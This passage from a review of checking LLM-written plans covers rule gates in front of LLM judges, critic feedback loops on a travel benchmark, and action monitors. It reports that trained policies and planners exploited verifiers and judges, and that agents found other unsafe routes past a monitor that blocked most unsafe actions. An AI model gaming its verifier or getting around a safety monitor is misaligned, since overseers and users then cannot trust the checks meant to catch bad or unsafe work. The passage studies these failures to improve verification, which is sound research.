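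Zhong and colleagues consider process rewards, which score each step rather than only the final answer, useful for ranking answers and guiding a search. But they cite DeepSeek's experience that in large-scale reinforcement learning the extra computation outweighs the benefit.

### Putting a rule before a judge

Gupta and Joshi found that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends on what it checks and who built it, which matters when developers combine a rule with a judge. A rule that demands an exact answer errs mostly by rejecting good answers, while a rule about the budget or opening hours errs mostly by accepting bad plans, since a plan can satisfy the rule and still be bad.

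If a rule states something every good plan must satisfy, it can serve as a gate, and the judge scores only the plans that pass. Suppose the gate passes all 200 good plans and 30% of the 800 bad ones. The judge then scores 440 plans instead of 1,000. If the judge still accepts 90% of good plans and 15% of bad ones, it accepts 180 good plans and 36 bad ones, so 83% of the accepted plans are good, compared with 60% without the gate.

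If a rule reliably recognises some good plans but misses others, the judge can instead be run on the plans the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues used this arrangement. With the rule and judge from the first example, the judge would accept 54 of the 60 good plans that the rule had rejected, bringing the total to 194 good plans accepted. It would also accept the same 120 bad plans as before, because the rule cannot block them. This is why the policy Huang and colleagues trained could exploit the trained verifier even though the rules had correctly rejected every "{".

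A rule-based gate would have rejected the lone bracket, since it isn't a plan. But a gate can't stop a planner from exploiting the judge with plans that pass the rules, as Goel and colleagues' planner did when it added needless complexity under a word limit. Adding more judges may help less than adding a rule, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide only about two independent votes.

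### Sending the errors back

A checker can also identify what the planner needs to fix. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a language model generate candidate plans and external programs check them. Only those programs guarantee that a plan is correct, and the guarantee covers only the conditions they check.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the idea to Xie and colleagues' travel benchmark:

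1. The software gives the language model the request, along with information about flights, hotels and other options.
2. The model writes a complete itinerary.
3. A set of critics, which the researchers made from the benchmark's own constraints, checks it.
4. If any critic finds a fault, the software adds all the error messages to the original prompt and asks for a new itinerary.
5. The loop ends when every critic accepts the itinerary or after ten rounds.

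Giving the planner error messages requires no training, because its weights don't change. An error message also gives the planner more information than a score would, because it can specify which constraint failed. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tested this method on 180 travel requests. In one comparison, it solved 15%, compared with 2.2% for asking the model to reason step by step and none for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions.

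The critics check the same constraints as the benchmark, so any itinerary they all accept should count as solved. The 15% is therefore how often the model found an acceptable itinerary within ten rounds. In the other 85% of cases, the critics detect the failure, so the system can report it to the user. Training a model on such constraints, as in *Planner-R1*, and giving them to a solver have both worked much better, though with different models and in a different setup.

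Checking single actions during a run is a weaker safeguard than checking the whole plan beforehand. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low. But a planner that receives only a refusal has to guess what to change, and its next attempt may be unsafe in a way that no rule covers.
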